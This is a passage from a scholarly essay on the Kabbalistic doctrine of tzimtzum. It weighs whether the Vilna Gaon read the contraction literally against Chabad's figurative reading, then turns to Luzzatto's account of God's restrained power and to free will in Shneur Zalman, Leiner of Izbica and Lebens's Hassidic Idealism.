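The Chabad tradition that the Gaon was a literalist predates Menachem Mendel Schneerson, the seventh rebbe, who made it well known. Naor quotes a letter in which Shelomo Zalman Schneerson (1830–1900), the rebbe of a Chabad branch at Kopyst, wrote that Hasidism takes the contraction figuratively, "as opposed to the opinion" of Ricchi and the Gaon. Elyashiv, from the other camp, also said that the Gaon took the contraction literally. Mordechai Pachter, a professor who compared the two traditions in a 2003 Hebrew article, was struck that they agreed on this.

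The two sides' agreement that the Gaon was a literalist is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is, because each had its own reason to want that answer. Elyashiv was a literalist himself and could use the Gaon's authority. For Chabad, a literalist Gaon makes a satisfying story, in which the great enemy of the Hasidim was mistaken and his best pupil quietly came round to their view. Neither tradition comes from anyone who knew the Gaon, since the rebbe of Kopyst was born 33 years after he died and Elyashiv 44 years after.

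There is one apparent report from the Gaon's lifetime. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Vilna Gaon in the Eyes of the Chassidim* quotes a letter of 1797 in which Shneur Zalman tells his followers in Vilna what people in his district had heard from the Gaon's disciples. According to them, the Gaon considered it heresy to believe that God is really found in lowly, earthly things, and he took "the whole earth is full of His glory" to refer to providence. This is very close to Ricchi's view. Shneur Zalman adds that the Gaon believed only a small part of Luria's Kabbalah had come from the prophet Elijah, and the rest was Luria's own wisdom, in badly corrupted manuscripts. If the Gaon held that opinion of the text, he might not have felt bound by its literal sense at all.

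This seems to be the letter first published in 1858 in *Matzref ha-Avodah*, an anonymous book from Königsberg, and again in 1902 in a history of the Chabad rebbes. Fraenkel considers the letter and the whole 1858 book forgeries. Naor disagrees with him about nearly everything else here, but also calls the letter forged. Chabad's edition of Shneur Zalman's correspondence nevertheless includes it. If the letter is a forgery, the offer of a signed exchange is doubtful too, since it seems to come from the same letter.

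Even a genuine letter would only be hearsay, since Shneur Zalman had never managed to speak to the Gaon. If the letter is forged, there is one less piece of evidence that the Gaon read the contraction literally, but the forgery is not evidence that he read it figuratively. It may also show what some people in 1858 expected Shneur Zalman to have said about him.

Chaim knew the Gaon, so he is the most important witness, though an indirect one. He interpreted tzimtzum as concealment without mentioning any disagreement with his teacher. Yosef Leib Sussman, a Jerusalem kabbalist, wrote to Schneerson several times to protest that Chaim, who adored the Gaon, could not have disagreed with him on something so basic, but Schneerson did not answer.

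Sussman's argument is good but not decisive, because Chaim departed from the Gaon in other ways. According to Shuchat, Chaim never signed a ban on the Hasidim and let Hasidic students into his academy. A loyal pupil who had changed his mind might also have kept quiet about it out of reverence. Still, a pupil's book is better evidence of what his teacher thought than the claims of people born decades later.

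### The pages missing from the *Tanya*

Shneur Zalman attacked the literal reading most openly in chapter 7 of the Gate of Unity and Faith, where he used God's knowledge to argue that God could not have left the world. He called the literalists "wise men in their own eyes" and asked God to forgive them. His students had the passage in manuscript, but he left it out when he published the *Tanya*. His heirs kept it for more than a century, until Shalom DovBer Schneersohn, the fifth rebbe, had it printed in 1900 in a new edition by the Romm press in Vilna.

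Naor thinks the obvious explanation is that the passage was indirectly aimed at the Gaon. Publishing it in the 1790s would have worsened a dangerous conflict, but by 1900 nobody in Vilna would have issued another ban.

Fraenkel thinks that Shneur Zalman meant neither the Gaon nor Ricchi by "wise in their own eyes." He notes that the early rabbis applied the phrase to the wicked, and that Shneur Zalman, who twice quotes Ricchi's *Mishnat Chasidim* in the *Tanya*, would hardly have quoted a man he considered wicked. By elimination, Fraenkel concludes that the phrase refers to the Sabbatians, such as Nehemiah Hayyun, whom Ergas had fought. He also thinks that fear of giving offence cannot explain the omission, because the missing section ran to several pages and Shneur Zalman could have crossed out two or three rude phrases and kept the rest. Finally, Fraenkel says it would have been hypocritical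 for Shneur Zalman to deride his chief opponent, since he wrote a letter after his release from prison in 1798 urging his followers to stay silent in the face of controversy.

Naor's answer about the Sabbatians is convincing. Rabbis usually cursed Sabbatians rather than asking God to forgive them. Aaron Halevi Horowitz, Shneur Zalman's leading pupil, was gentler still in a parallel passage of 1820, which attributed the literalists' mistake to a lack of understanding. Nobody would have needed to suppress an attack on Sabbatians either, because the Gaon and his followers also detested them.

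Fraenkel's last two arguments do not help him much. Even without the insults, the passage would have been a long refutation of the literal reading, and anyone who held that reading would have noticed. Most of its contents also appear elsewhere in the *Tanya*, as Fraenkel says, so Shneur Zalman lost little by cutting it. The letter on silence fits the omission, since someone who valued silence would leave such a passage out.

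Ricchi fits the passage best, because he held the view that Shneur Zalman describes, that God removed himself from the world and supervises it from above. Shneur Zalman could have respected Ricchi's digest of Kabbalah while rejecting what he said in another book. Schneerson seems to have read the passage this way. A Chassidisher Derher reports that at a festival meal in 1970, Schneerson's brother-in-law referred to the literalists as "those who were mistaken". Schneerson replied that it was hard to call them that when great scholars such as Ricchi were among them. He thought that logic applies only to what came after the contraction, so no argument could prove that God was unable to limit himself. He also thought that Shneur Zalman objected because Ricchi had tried to make the withdrawal reasonable, with his picture of the king at the window.

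The passage may still have offended the Gaon's followers, and Shneur Zalman may have expected it to, even if he was answering a book from 1737. That would explain the omission without making the passage evidence of what the Gaon believed. Abraham Isaac Kook, the chief rabbi, was stricter. When an author wrote in 1933 that the "wise men" were Ricchi and the Gaon, Kook asked him to retract the claim.

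### Dessler's proclamation and Schneerson's reply

In the late 1930s Eliyahu Dessler, the teacher of ethics who held that creation is real only relative to itself, tried to end the argument. He was living in London, where he spent long hours discussing Kabbalah with Yitzchak Horowitz, a Chabad Hasid raising funds for the sixth rebbe. Dessler wanted Horowitz to join him in signing a proclamation that Shneur Zalman and Chaim did not really disagree about the contraction. In a 1938 letter, which Fraenkel quotes, he wrote that because their generation needed unity, it was right to publicise that there were "no differences of opinion in the essence of these issues".

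Dessler knew the Chabad side well. He had studied with a pupil of Eizik of Homel, and Eizik had written that Mitnagdim barely have the faith that all is God. Dessler told the sixth rebbe that he had often asked learned Hasidim how Shneur Zalman's view differed from the Gaon's, and that "no-one answers me clearly". But he took his idea of the Gaon's view from Chaim's book, so his argument depends on Chaim having agreed with the Gaon, his teacher.

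Schneerson, the sixth rebbe's son-in-law, answered from Paris in February 1939 in a letter to a London rabbi acting as go-between. In the translation in *I Will Write It In Their Hearts* (Sichos In English), he says he was "amazed" by the proposal and doubts that anyone who made it could have studied Kabbalah. He then distinguishes four positions, according to whether the contraction was a withdrawal or a concealment and whether it affected only God's light or also its source, God himself.

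| Kind of contraction | What it affected | Who held this, according to Schneerson |
|---|---|---|
| Literal withdrawal | God's essence as well as his light | The Mitnagdim of Shneur Zalman's time |
| Literal withdrawal | Only the light | Nobody named |
| Concealment | God's essence as well as his light | Chaim of Volozhin |
| Concealment | Only the light, and only its lowest level | Chabad |

Schneerson does not explicitly assign the Gaon to any of these positions. He writes that Chaim differed from the Gaon, which suggests that the Gaon held the first position, although the second would also fit. He says that the Mitnagdim in general took the saying that no place is empty of God to refer to providence, and argued that God's presence everywhere would conflict with the laws about praying and studying in filthy places. He also recalls that a history of the Chabad rebbes contains a letter on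 the subject by Shneur Zalman. The editors' note identifies this as the letter that Fraenkel and Naor call forged. Schneerson suggests that the *Tanya* influenced Chaim, but admits he has no definite proof.

The scheme is useful even if Schneerson was wrong about the Gaon. It shows how Dessler could be right that Chaim and Shneur Zalman both rejected a real withdrawal, and still miss a difference between them over whether God's essence is hidden. That difference mattered a great deal in Chabad. But it would be hard to use it to explain a ban, a public burning and several arrests, and nobody seems to have tried to do so.

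Dessler dropped the proclamation.

### Fraenkel's case for agreement

Fraenkel revived Dessler's project in 2015 on a larger scale. He argues that the Gaon, Chaim and Shneur Zalman held the same view as Elyashiv, because they too placed the contraction in kingdom (*malchut*) and so left everything above it unchanged. On this reading, God is absent as far as kingdom is concerned but fully present in everything higher, so one speaks of absence when looking from below and of presence when looking from above.

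To support this, Fraenkel compares Elyashiv's words about kingdom with a similar line from the *Tanya*, where Shneur Zalman writes that God's attribute of kingdom is the attribute of "Tzimtzum and concealment". Schneerson's statement that the contraction affected only the lowest level of the light also supports his case. Fraenkel enjoys the fact that Elyashiv, the staunchest of the later literalists, agrees here with the head of Chabad.

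Naor replies that the distinction between the two perspectives is valuable but that Fraenkel overuses it. He says it is too simple to assume that every literalist was speaking from the human perspective and every figurative reader from God's. His main counterexample is chapter 15 of *Yosher Levav*, where Ricchi reverses this pairing.

Fraenkel complains in return that Naor never mentions kingdom, which is central to the argument. The complaint is fair, but placing the contraction in kingdom still leaves open whether it was literal. Two people could agree that the contraction happened in kingdom and changed nothing above it, yet disagree about whether anything was removed or only concealed. Fraenkel has shown that Shneur Zalman and Elyashiv are both talking about kingdom. But Shneur Zalman writes about concealment there, and Elyashiv writes that he accepts the literal reading as Ricchi describes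 it.

The likeness between the two men's words is also not direct evidence of what the Gaon believed. Fraenkel recommends giving more weight to what each man held than to what the two sides said about each other. That is good advice when each man's views are well documented, but there is very little evidence of the Gaon's, and one of the few things he certainly did was call the Hasidic teaching a perversion of scripture. On Fraenkel's account, he was condemning a doctrine he shared. This could have happened, because he refused to meet the Hasidim and relied on hostile witnesses, but the claim needs better evidence than a shared technical term.

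Fraenkel ends his essay by hoping that the study of Chaim's book will bring unity to the Jewish world, and Naor calls peace between the camps his "fondest wish". Chabad writers have the opposite stake, because if the Gaon took tzimtzum literally, they can present Chaim's book as their own victory. These motives don't make either side wrong, but each side is most confident on the points the documents don't cover, which is a reason to trust both less on the Gaon than on their own teachers.

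### How far "Gaon literal, Chabad figurative" holds

The second half of the formula is secure, because Shneur Zalman rejected a literal withdrawal in writing and his successors kept to that. The first half, that the Gaon took the contraction literally, is a guess, and perhaps slightly less likely than not. His letter makes it probable that he rejected the Hasidic teaching about God's presence in things. To conclude that he also believed in a literal contraction, one has to set aside the notes on *Sifra di-Tzeniuta* and suppose that Chaim contradicted him without saying so. Proof that the notes are not the Gaon's would make it more likely that he did believe in one.

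The formula misdescribes the two camps. Elyashiv and Chaim both belonged to the Gaon's school, but only Elyashiv was a literalist. Chaim's book, *Nefesh HaChaim*, was close enough to Hasidic thought that when the rebbe of Gur asked Kook how he knew so much about Hasidism, Kook said he had studied the book.

The camps did disagree about whether a person's sense of what God wants can override the law. Shuchat quotes the Seer of Lublin, a Hasidic master who died in 1815, on reciting the Shema late. The Seer said that a man who waits because he thinks he will then pray with more love should not worry about the deadline, even if his evil inclination tells him he is doing wrong. The Seer cited a Talmudic saying that praises a transgression committed for the sake of heaven. Chaim answered that this kind of service was allowed only before God gave the Torah. He asked why there would need to be 613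 commandments if good intentions were enough.

Both men could have believed that God fills the world and still have disagreed about when to pray. Chaim seems to have thought the practical question mattered more. When a relative was drawn to the Hasidim, Chaim did not try to talk him out of it, but asked him to make studying Talmud his main service of God, to keep the laws of the Talmud, and not to speak about the Gaon.

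## Luzzatto: power held back, not presence removed

Moshe Chaim Luzzatto (1707–1746), a kabbalist and poet from Padua, died a generation before the bans in Vilna and later had admirers in both camps. He understood the contraction as God's decision to use his power on a scale that suits finite creatures, though he could have done anything. God does not have to leave any place to limit his power in this way.

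Luzzatto believed that a heavenly voice spoke to him, which alarmed rabbis still watching for Sabbatians. Ergas wrote a letter to find out whether to suspect him. *Kabbalah and Rationalism In the Works of Mosheh Ḥayyim Luzzatto* (Guetta, 2014) reports that in 1730 the authorities ordered Luzzatto to stop publishing on Kabbalah. He nevertheless explained his system in two very different books. *Klach Pitchei Chokhmah* ("138 Openings of Wisdom") states 138 principles of Luria's Kabbalah and explains them phrase by phrase. *Da'at Tevunot*, a 1734 dialogue between the soul and the intellect, covers much of the same ground without openly mentioning Kabbalah. This was prudent, but Guetta doubts that prudence was the main reason, because Luzzatto argues so urgently for clear explanation.

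### Setting limitlessness aside

Luzzatto discusses the contraction in the twenty-fourth opening of *138 Openings of Wisdom*. Ein Sof, which he identifies with God's supreme will, has endless powers, and human beings are connected with almost none of them. They exist because of one, the power to make things that exist apart from God. God has this power because he is good, and whatever is good gives good to others. This power was as limitless as the rest until God limited it so that it would produce finite creatures.

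Luzzatto argues that God contracted for the sake of creation, and only in the power that creation depends on. Creation is the only known result of the contraction, and if God had contracted for another purpose, there would have been another result. The argument is not conclusive, because a contraction in one of God's other powers might have results that no creature could detect. But then nobody would have any reason to talk about it, and Luria's doctrine is about the contraction that made room for a world.

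Luzzatto treats Luria's circle as an image in a prophetic vision that needs explaining. The circle stands for the one power that God limited, and the light around it for all the powers he left unlimited. The space is "void" of God in the sense that this one power is no longer unlimited. Asking where God went is therefore like asking where a strong man's strength goes when he picks up an egg. Ricchi had used a similar comparison to defend God's departure from the space, but for Luzzatto the contraction is only restraint, and God does not depart. Luzzatto writes that God is "certainly capable of much more, but He did not want to do more."

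Luzzatto also tries to explain how a limited power could come from an unlimited one. The limited way of acting was already in Ein Sof, but only as a possibility that God's limitlessness ruled out. He compares this to the way the idea of death includes life, since death makes no sense without the life it ends but does nothing to keep life going. When God kept his limitlessness away from this possibility, it became actual. The contraction also has a positive role, because God wants finite things to exist and, by contracting, keeps them and their limits in being. Luzzatto places the root of judgment in these limits, much as ibn Tabul had connected judgment with the contraction.

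This reading avoids Ergas's objection that only bodies contract, since holding back strength does not require a body. It is weaker against his objection that God does not change, because a God who sets his limitlessness aside seems to pass from one state to another. Luzzatto can reply that he is describing God's acts, not God's essence. That reply leaves open whether God's essence fills the space. A follower of Chabad could say that it does, and Ricchi could say that it doesn't, without changing Luzzatto's account of power.

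Yaakov Feldman, a rabbi who has published a long series of commentaries on Luzzatto, calls the contraction an act of "Self-suppression", as opposed to stepping aside or physically shrinking. Luzzatto is hard to place in the old dispute because he resembles the literalists in treating the restraint as real, and not just as how things look to creatures, but does not need God to be absent from anywhere. He also knew the idea that the contraction looks different from God's side and from ours, since Naor lists the twenty-seventh opening among the sources for it.

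### Did the Gaon's school take this over?

The Vilna Gaon seems to have agreed with Luzzatto about what Kabbalah can discuss. A reader's comment under Sedley's post on the contraction quotes the first of the Gaon's "Ten Principles", according to which the kabbalists speak of God's will, providence and actions, and "did not speak about His Essence at all". The commenter infers that if the Gaon took the contraction literally, he must have meant that something other than God's essence contracted. If the quotation is accurate, the inference is good, and it counts against Sedley's statement that for the Gaon the essence withdrew and the will stayed.

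This does not show that the Gaon got the idea from Luzzatto. A century earlier, Menahem Azariah of Fano had already become associated with the view that the contraction took place only in the will. The Gaon could certainly have read Luzzatto, since Naor cites an edition of *Klach* printed in 1785 at Koretz, in what is now western Ukraine, twelve years before the Gaon died. Guetta mentions that the Gaon was interested in Luzzatto's ethics. Kavvanah's *Nefesh HaTzimtzum, Avinoam Fraenkel and his translation of Nefesh HaChaim* (2016) criticizes Fraenkel for playing down Luzzatto's influence. The same post says that Eastern European kabbalists of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries generally agreed that the contraction was not a true withdrawal, or at least did not take place in God's essence.

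The claim that God's essence did not contract was widespread in Lithuania and could have had several sources. Luzzatto's further claim, that God is holding back power he could use, is harder to find there. Chaim of Volozhin, as Ross describes him, explains the contraction as a limit on what creatures can perceive, and Elyashiv called himself a literalist. The Gaon's school probably shared Luzzatto's caution about God's essence without adopting his whole explanation.

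### Good that is earned

Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Purpose of Creation in the Thought of the Ramchal* (Luzzatto's Hebrew acronym) translates the passages where he explains why God would hold back. Luzzatto holds that God created the world to give the greatest possible good. An unlimited power to give would presumably have made creatures perfect at once, but Luzzatto thinks this would have been a worse gift. In the fourth opening of *Klach*, God wants the good to be so complete that the people who receive it will not even be ashamed. In *Da'at Tevunot*, the soul recalls the intellect's teaching that people had to receive this good "through merit and not as charity". God therefore gave them free choice and attached reward and punishment to their choices.

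Suppose a swimming teacher wants a class of six-year-olds to have the pleasure of having swum across the pool themselves. She could tow each of them across in a minute, but that wouldn't give them this pleasure. So she stands in the water with her hands at her sides while they thrash about and swallow water. She is as close to them as she would be if she were towing them, and holds back only her strength.

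Luzzatto appeals to the shame of receiving charity, but he also holds that good is more perfect when it comes from within the person. If shame were his only reason, it would be a serious objection that God, who decides what people feel ashamed of, could have made people who don't mind charity. But even people who were happy to receive charity would lack the more perfect good that comes from within. The argument requires only that some of the good be people's own doing. They couldn't earn all of it, because they owe God their existence.

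A world in which people can earn good by choosing it must also let them choose wrong, which can do great harm. Feldman (2004), in *A Condensation of Rabbi Moshe Chaim Luzzatto's "Da'at Tevunot"*, describes the present age as one in which God hides his face and neither right nor wrong is as clear-cut as it could be. This makes choice possible, but it also lets wrong grow stronger. God's goodness still shows, though less than it could. If earned good were all that God intended, it would be hard to explain to the victims of other people's choices why it was worth their suffering, but Luzzatto's account does not end with earned good.

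### Judgment and unity

Luzzatto describes two ways God runs the world. Under the rule by judgment, God responds to what people do, rewarding the righteous and punishing the wicked, so human acts change what happens. Under the rule by unity, God steers everything to a good end he has already fixed. He does this unseen, using even the acts of people who oppose him. At the end everyone will see that no power ever stood against God's, and Luzzatto calls this revelation of God's unity "the delight of the souls".

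In *Da'at Tevunot* the soul asks why the second kind of rule is necessary, since earned good already seems to explain the world. The intellect answers that the prophets promise God will redeem Israel even without merit, take away the evil inclination and make people serve him. None of this fits a world built only on reward and punishment, which would go on for ever, with some people always choosing well and others badly. The intellect concludes that "the ultimate intent is not about reward and punishment, but about general repair", and that God in his wisdom combined the two. Yeshivat Har Etzion observes that earned good concerns an individual's life, while the revelation of God's unity explains the whole course of history.

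Luzzatto restated this in Luria's terms a few months later, in a short treatise, *Kelalim Rishonim*. As Guetta explains it, the residue here corresponds to the hiding of God's face and the ray to its disclosure. For now the two are mixed, and so are good and evil. At the end the ray will reabsorb the residue, and unity will govern alone.

Yeshivat Har Etzion gives Haman, the villain of the Book of Esther, as an example of how God can use his enemies. As the Persian king's chief minister, Haman obtains a decree to kill all the Jews and builds a gallows for Mordecai, who has refused to bow to him. The king then hangs Haman on it. In terms of judgment, Haman is punished for planning a massacre, and he could have escaped punishment by giving up the plan. But under the rule by unity, his rise to power, his decree and his gallows also helped to save the people he meant to destroy.

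Both accounts can be true of the same hanging because they explain different things. Judgment explains why Haman deserved to die, and unity explains how God brought good out of his crime. That good doesn't excuse Haman, who intended none of it.

It is harder to say whether Haman had to do what he did. If the rescue depended on his gallows, God needed him to build it, and his choice seems predetermined. Luzzatto's scheme leaves more room for choice if God could have reached the same end whatever Haman decided. Mordecai's warning in the Book of Esther supports this reading. He tells Esther, the Jewish queen, that if she keeps silent, help will come to the Jews from somewhere else, but she and her family will perish. Her decision determines who saves the Jews and what happens to her, but they will survive either way.

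### Choosing the route but not the destination

Feldman, in *Da’at Tevunot 1:8 (# 40 [continued])*, explains that for Luzzatto, people can perfect themselves by choosing well. If they don't, they can repent or suffer the consequences of their sins, and God's unity will be revealed in any case. Free will lasts only for the six thousand years humanity has been given to serve God. After that, people will be like angels, with no inclination to do wrong.

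Guetta sees "an unresolved contradiction" here, because if redemption is certain, it is unclear why anyone should work for it. In *Klach*, God will impose perfection on the world even if people contribute too little. In *Da'at Tevunot*, the soul raises the problem, and the intellect replies only by quoting verses to show that redemption does not depend on human behaviour. Guetta finds this answer "rather disappointing" in an otherwise carefully argued book.

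Luzzatto can answer part of the objection, because the end of history can be fixed while each person's share in it still depends on how he lived. Suppose the swimming teacher has decided that every child will be on the far side by noon, and she will tow anyone who hasn't made it. This doesn't make swimming pointless, because the children who swim across will have done something the others have not. Luzzatto likewise says that once God's unity has been revealed, people will receive the reward for the service they have done.

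But people whom God makes perfect without their earning it are a problem for Luzzatto. They receive their good as charity, which God held back his power to avoid. Luzzatto might say that they earn it by suffering for their sins, but a person achieves nothing by being punished unless it leads him to repent. Or he might say that they receive less than the others, but then the repair is not as general as he promised. Guetta's criticism seems right about these people, even if it is too strong as a criticism of the whole scheme.

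For everyone else, choosing only the route is still a considerable freedom. All people die, but few conclude that what they do beforehand makes no difference. On Luzzatto's account, nobody can make the world end badly. That is a comfort to anyone losing a fight against evil, though it also means that no one's help is indispensable.

God's unused power still shapes the lives of the people he leaves alone. Luzzatto writes that God used exactly as much power as he had calculated would serve his purpose, so God chose how much room creatures have, as a swimming teacher chooses the depth of the water. The children swim by their own efforts, but they cannot drown while the teacher is there, even if she never touches them. In the same way, people can do real evil but cannot make it last. They are also free by God's permission, until a date he has set. Political philosophers who worry about domination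 would object to that, however kind God is. The objection would probably have puzzled Luzzatto, who thought that a will wholly independent of God was impossible.

That belief causes Luzzatto more trouble than the unused power does. The children can move their arms without the teacher, but in the first opening of *Klach*, as Yeshivat Har Etzion translates it, Luzzatto says of God that "no other will exists except through Him". If so, God cannot make people free just by holding back his power. He also has to keep each person's will in existence at the moment of choosing without deciding what it chooses.

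## Human choice when nothing is outside God

Philosophers call a choice libertarian if the person could have done otherwise and nothing besides that person settles the outcome. A woman who finds a purse on a bus and returns it chooses freely in this sense if she could have kept it and the decision was up to her. Hasdai Crescas, a Spanish Jewish philosopher who died around 1410, had a less demanding view of freedom. Lebens (2021), in *Is God a person?*, explains that for Crescas people are free when they act on their own preferences, even if God fixed those preferences in advance. This kind of freedom is compatible with any reading of the contraction, because God can give people preferences whether he fills the world or has left it. Libertarian choice is harder to defend if nothing exists besides God, because it requires someone other than God to make the decision.

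### Hiding as a condition of choice

Chabad teachers hold that God makes choice possible by hiding his presence. If creatures saw it openly, they would have no sense of a will of their own and so could not choose.

The parts of this argument appear in different chapters of the *Tanya*. *Divine Contractions*, by Goldschmidt and Lebens, quotes the sixth chapter of the Gate of Unity and Faith, where Shneur Zalman writes that the hiding makes heaven and earth appear "as if they were independently existing entities". He does not mention choice there, but in the fourteenth chapter of the book's first part he says that everyone has the choice and the ability to turn from evil in deed, speech and thought, though most people cannot rid their hearts of the desire for it.

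Together the two passages suggest why choice requires God's presence to be hidden. A person who perceived what keeps her in existence would be like the ray inside the sun, and would no longer find in herself anyone separate from God. Without a separate self, she could not want something that God does not want for her, and so could not be tempted. God's open presence would therefore prevent her from sinning even apart from any fear it caused.

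Some religious philosophers make the milder claim that if God's existence were too obvious, nobody could bring themselves to disobey him, much as few drivers speed with a police car behind them. According to Lebens's *Revelation through Concealment*, John Schellenberg, a philosopher who argues for atheism, replies that believers still sin, so God could let everyone know that he exists without making his presence felt at every moment. Joseph Albo, a fifteenth-century Spanish rabbi, thought that God could protect freedom even from overwhelming evidence. In his reading, Pharaoh could not have freely chosen to let the Israelites go after the plagues, so God hardened his heart to give him back a choice.

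Schellenberg's answer works against the milder claim, but Chabad teachers could accept it, because they think God has to hide how little creatures are apart from him, not his existence. Albo's remedy of a harder heart would not help someone who saw this either, because they would have lost their sense of self.

But people can feel that they have a will without having one. A child turning the wheel of a fairground car thinks she is steering, although the car runs on a track. She would lose that feeling if she noticed the track, but hiding the track does not connect the wheel to anything. In the same way, God's hiding could be necessary for people to feel free and still leave every decision to God.

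Shneur Zalman thought that people really do make choices. A letter in the fourth part of the *Tanya* defends the passage in *Tzavaat ha-Rivash* about the man who talks during someone else's prayers. In it he says that a person who has been struck or cursed should not be angry, because God had already decreed the harm and has many agents who could carry it out. God's power even sustains the attacker while he strikes. Yet the attacker is guilty, because he freely chose evil. He could have refused, and God would have used another agent. Similarly, in Luzzatto's scheme, the end of history does not depend on any one person's help.

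Shneur Zalman's account therefore requires God both to conceal himself and to leave the attacker's decision to the attacker. The second requirement depends on how God uses his power rather than on how well he is concealed.

### Leiner: all is in the hands of heaven

Mordechai Yosef Leiner (1801–1854), a Hasidic master in the Polish town of Izbica, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He agreed that God hides himself, but he thought God also hides the fact that everything is his doing, including what people take for their own decisions. Leiner held that people will seem to have choice only until redemption, when they will see that God's will was at work in everything they did.

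The Talmud says that everything is in the hands of heaven except the fear of heaven, which is usually taken to mean that God lets people choose whether to obey him. In *The Izbicer Rebbe and Freewill*, a post for the Association for the Philosophy of Judaism, Lebens writes that Leiner was willing "in certain moods" to say that even the fear of heaven is in the hands of heaven.

Leiner found the change of view in the grammar of Isaiah 66:9, where God asks whether he will bring a child to the point of birth and not let it be born. The verse starts in the future tense and ends in the past. Lebens explains that Leiner took this to mean that a religious person faces an open future full of doubt, and later looks back and sees that God was there all along.

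Parents know that their child's conception was a matter of luck, but when they first hold the baby, it can seem to them that this child had to exist. Leiner, on Lebens's account, treats such moments as insight into a truth that people cannot put into words. A sceptic would say instead that they show how much the parents love the baby. The sceptic has a point, because if people can feel free without being free, they can also feel that something was necessary when it was not.

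### Zimri and Pinchas

Leiner's most notorious teaching is about the killing of Zimri, an Israelite chief in the Book of Numbers. While Israelite men are sinning with Moabite women, Zimri brings a Midianite woman into the camp in front of Moses. Pinchas, a grandson of Aaron the priest, kills them both with a spear, and God rewards him with a covenant of peace. The rabbis of the Talmud used Zimri as the standard example of a sinner who expects the reward of a righteous man.

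In *Mei HaShiloach*, the collection of his teachings, Leiner argues that Zimri was not an ordinary adulterer, since God would not have given an adulterer a whole section of the Torah. Leiner describes ten levels of sexual passion. At the first, a man dresses up and goes out looking for sin. At each later level, he has less freedom to escape it. At the tenth, he has kept away from temptation and resisted until he has no strength left, but his desire still overpowers him. Leiner says that the act then "is surely the will of God".

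In Leiner's reading, Zimri had reached the tenth level. According to the Hebrew text in Sefaria's *Pinchas Sources*, Leiner adds that the woman had been Zimri's destined partner since the six days of creation, which he says he found in Luria's writings, and that Moses held back from condemning Zimri to death. Pinchas knew none of this and judged by human reason, like a youth who could not fully understand the matter. God still loved him and agreed with him, because as far as Pinchas understood, he had done a great thing and risked his life for it.

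The ten levels are hard to combine with the claim that God does everything. If he does, the man who dresses up to go out sinning is also carrying out God's will, and there is no reason to single out the tenth level. Leiner could reply that the levels describe how much a person can know. Someone who has used up all his strength can tell that his own will was not responsible, while someone at the first level cannot. This reply is doubtful, because a man who holds on to a cliff edge until his fingers give way has shown that he could not hold on any longer, but not that God wanted him to fall, unless one already believes that God wants whatever happens.

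The teaching is also risky to live by, because only the man about to give in can judge whether he has used up all his strength. He has more to gain than Chaim of Volozhin's student in the alley, who stood to gain only a few minutes of study.

Serebryanski (2026), a rabbi commenting on the same story, accepts that the two were destined for each other from the beginning of creation, but says the time was wrong and still blames Zimri. Zimri "acted upon a misinterpretation of the information that he possessed" and did not look into the details. Moses also saw the connection, knew it was too early, and was unsure how God wanted him to respond. On this reading, Zimri was free in the ordinary sense because he could have asked.

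Another way to soften Leiner's teaching is to read it as a description of experience. Hefter, in *Phenomenology, Affirmation, Nietzsche and R. Mordechai Yosef Leiner of Izbica*, looks in Leiner for a religion that makes no claims about a reality beyond human life. If that is right, "all is in the hands of heaven" might express how a life looks to someone who has come to accept it, which would not contradict his belief that he made his own choices. This reading fits the newborn child well but Zimri less well, because Leiner says that Pinchas was wrong about Zimri, and that seems to be a claim about what Zimri did, not just about how anyone felt.

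### A story that God tells

Lebens, by contrast, built a metaphysics out of Leiner. He started from Leiner's comment, quoted in Tikkun's *Characters in a Divine Story*, that the affairs of this world are "but a dream in need of interpretation". In *God and his imaginary friends* (2014), Lebens asked what follows if the world is a dream in God's mind or a story he is telling. He and Tyron Goldschmidt then argued that anyone who believes in a perfect God should accept that it is. They call the view Hassidic Idealism. In its radical form, God's mind is the only mind, and everything else is an idea in it, as Hamlet is an idea of Shakespeare's.

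Goldschmidt and Lebens give three arguments, the first from God's power. If God is all-powerful, every feature that a thing might have lacked depends wholly on his will. And when all of a thing's features depend wholly on the will of one mind, the thing is an idea in that mind. The colours on a canvas are not a counterexample, because they depend on paint and light as well as on the painter's will. Goldschmidt and Lebens admit that they cannot prove the second step, but offer it as the best explanation of why nobody has found a clear exception.

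Human choice may be an exception to the claim that everything depends wholly on God. Defenders of the claim say that even a free act is subject to God's veto, and that God can will a painting by respecting the artist's freedom and sustaining what she does. But an editor can have a veto over every article in a newspaper without the ideas in them being hers. And if God respects the artist's freedom, the painting depends partly on her, and so not wholly on God.

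Their argument from God's rationality starts from the premise that he does nothing pointless. They assume that he created the world for the sake of creatures' moral and experiential lives, and that those lives would be the same if creatures were only ideas in his mind. Making creatures outside his mind would then be as pointless as Shakespeare making a flesh-and-blood prince to finish the play. Mullins (2022), in *Creation and Idealism in Analytic Jewish Philosophy*, replies that physical things are valuable in themselves, which gives God a reason to make them. Libertarian choice might be another reason to make creatures outside his mind. The argument works only if a choice inside a story is worth as much as a choice outside one, and someone who values libertarian freedom will probably deny that.

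The third argument is that God could always make a better world, for example by adding one more happy rabbit. A perfectly good and rational God would not make a world worse than another he could have made, so he would make none. But he may still imagine a world that he would not make, just as a novelist who would never commit a murder may write about one.

Goldschmidt and Lebens use these arguments to explain why creation needed a contraction. God's perfection leaves no room for a world, in a logical rather than a spatial sense. A literalist can say that God gave up some of his perfection. On the story view, he only imagines giving it up. He appears in his own story as a less than perfect creator, but as its teller he is unchanged. This view is a modern version of the concealment reading, and it clearly answers Abraham's question about what the metaphor of contraction stands for.

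### Could Hamlet have done otherwise?

Within the story of *Hamlet*, the prince can choose whether to challenge his uncle, even though Shakespeare decides everything he does. Someone who says that Hamlet had no choice because Shakespeare had already written the ending has missed the point of the play. Lebens suggests that Leiner thought of people in the same way. On this reading, God imagines people as free, and since to be real is to be imagined by God, their freedom is as real as they are. Leiner can also say that God decides everything they do, because that is true from outside the story, while their freedom is true within it.

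When Lebens first proposed this, Goldschmidt objected in a comment under the post that being free means being able to do a thing and being able not to do it. God could imagine Eve eating the fruit and label the picture "Eve eats freely", but the label would not explain how she could have left the fruit alone.

Aaron Segal, another philosopher, pressed the point with a dilemma. Suppose that in our story God does not determine what we do. If he does not determine it outside the story either, the original conflict between God's control and human choice comes back. If he does, then all we have is a story in which we are free, and there are many false stories like that.

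Lebens replied that truth is always relative to some language or story, so there is no neutral standpoint from which to call our story false. He added that our story is not just one among many, because God's storytelling makes things real.

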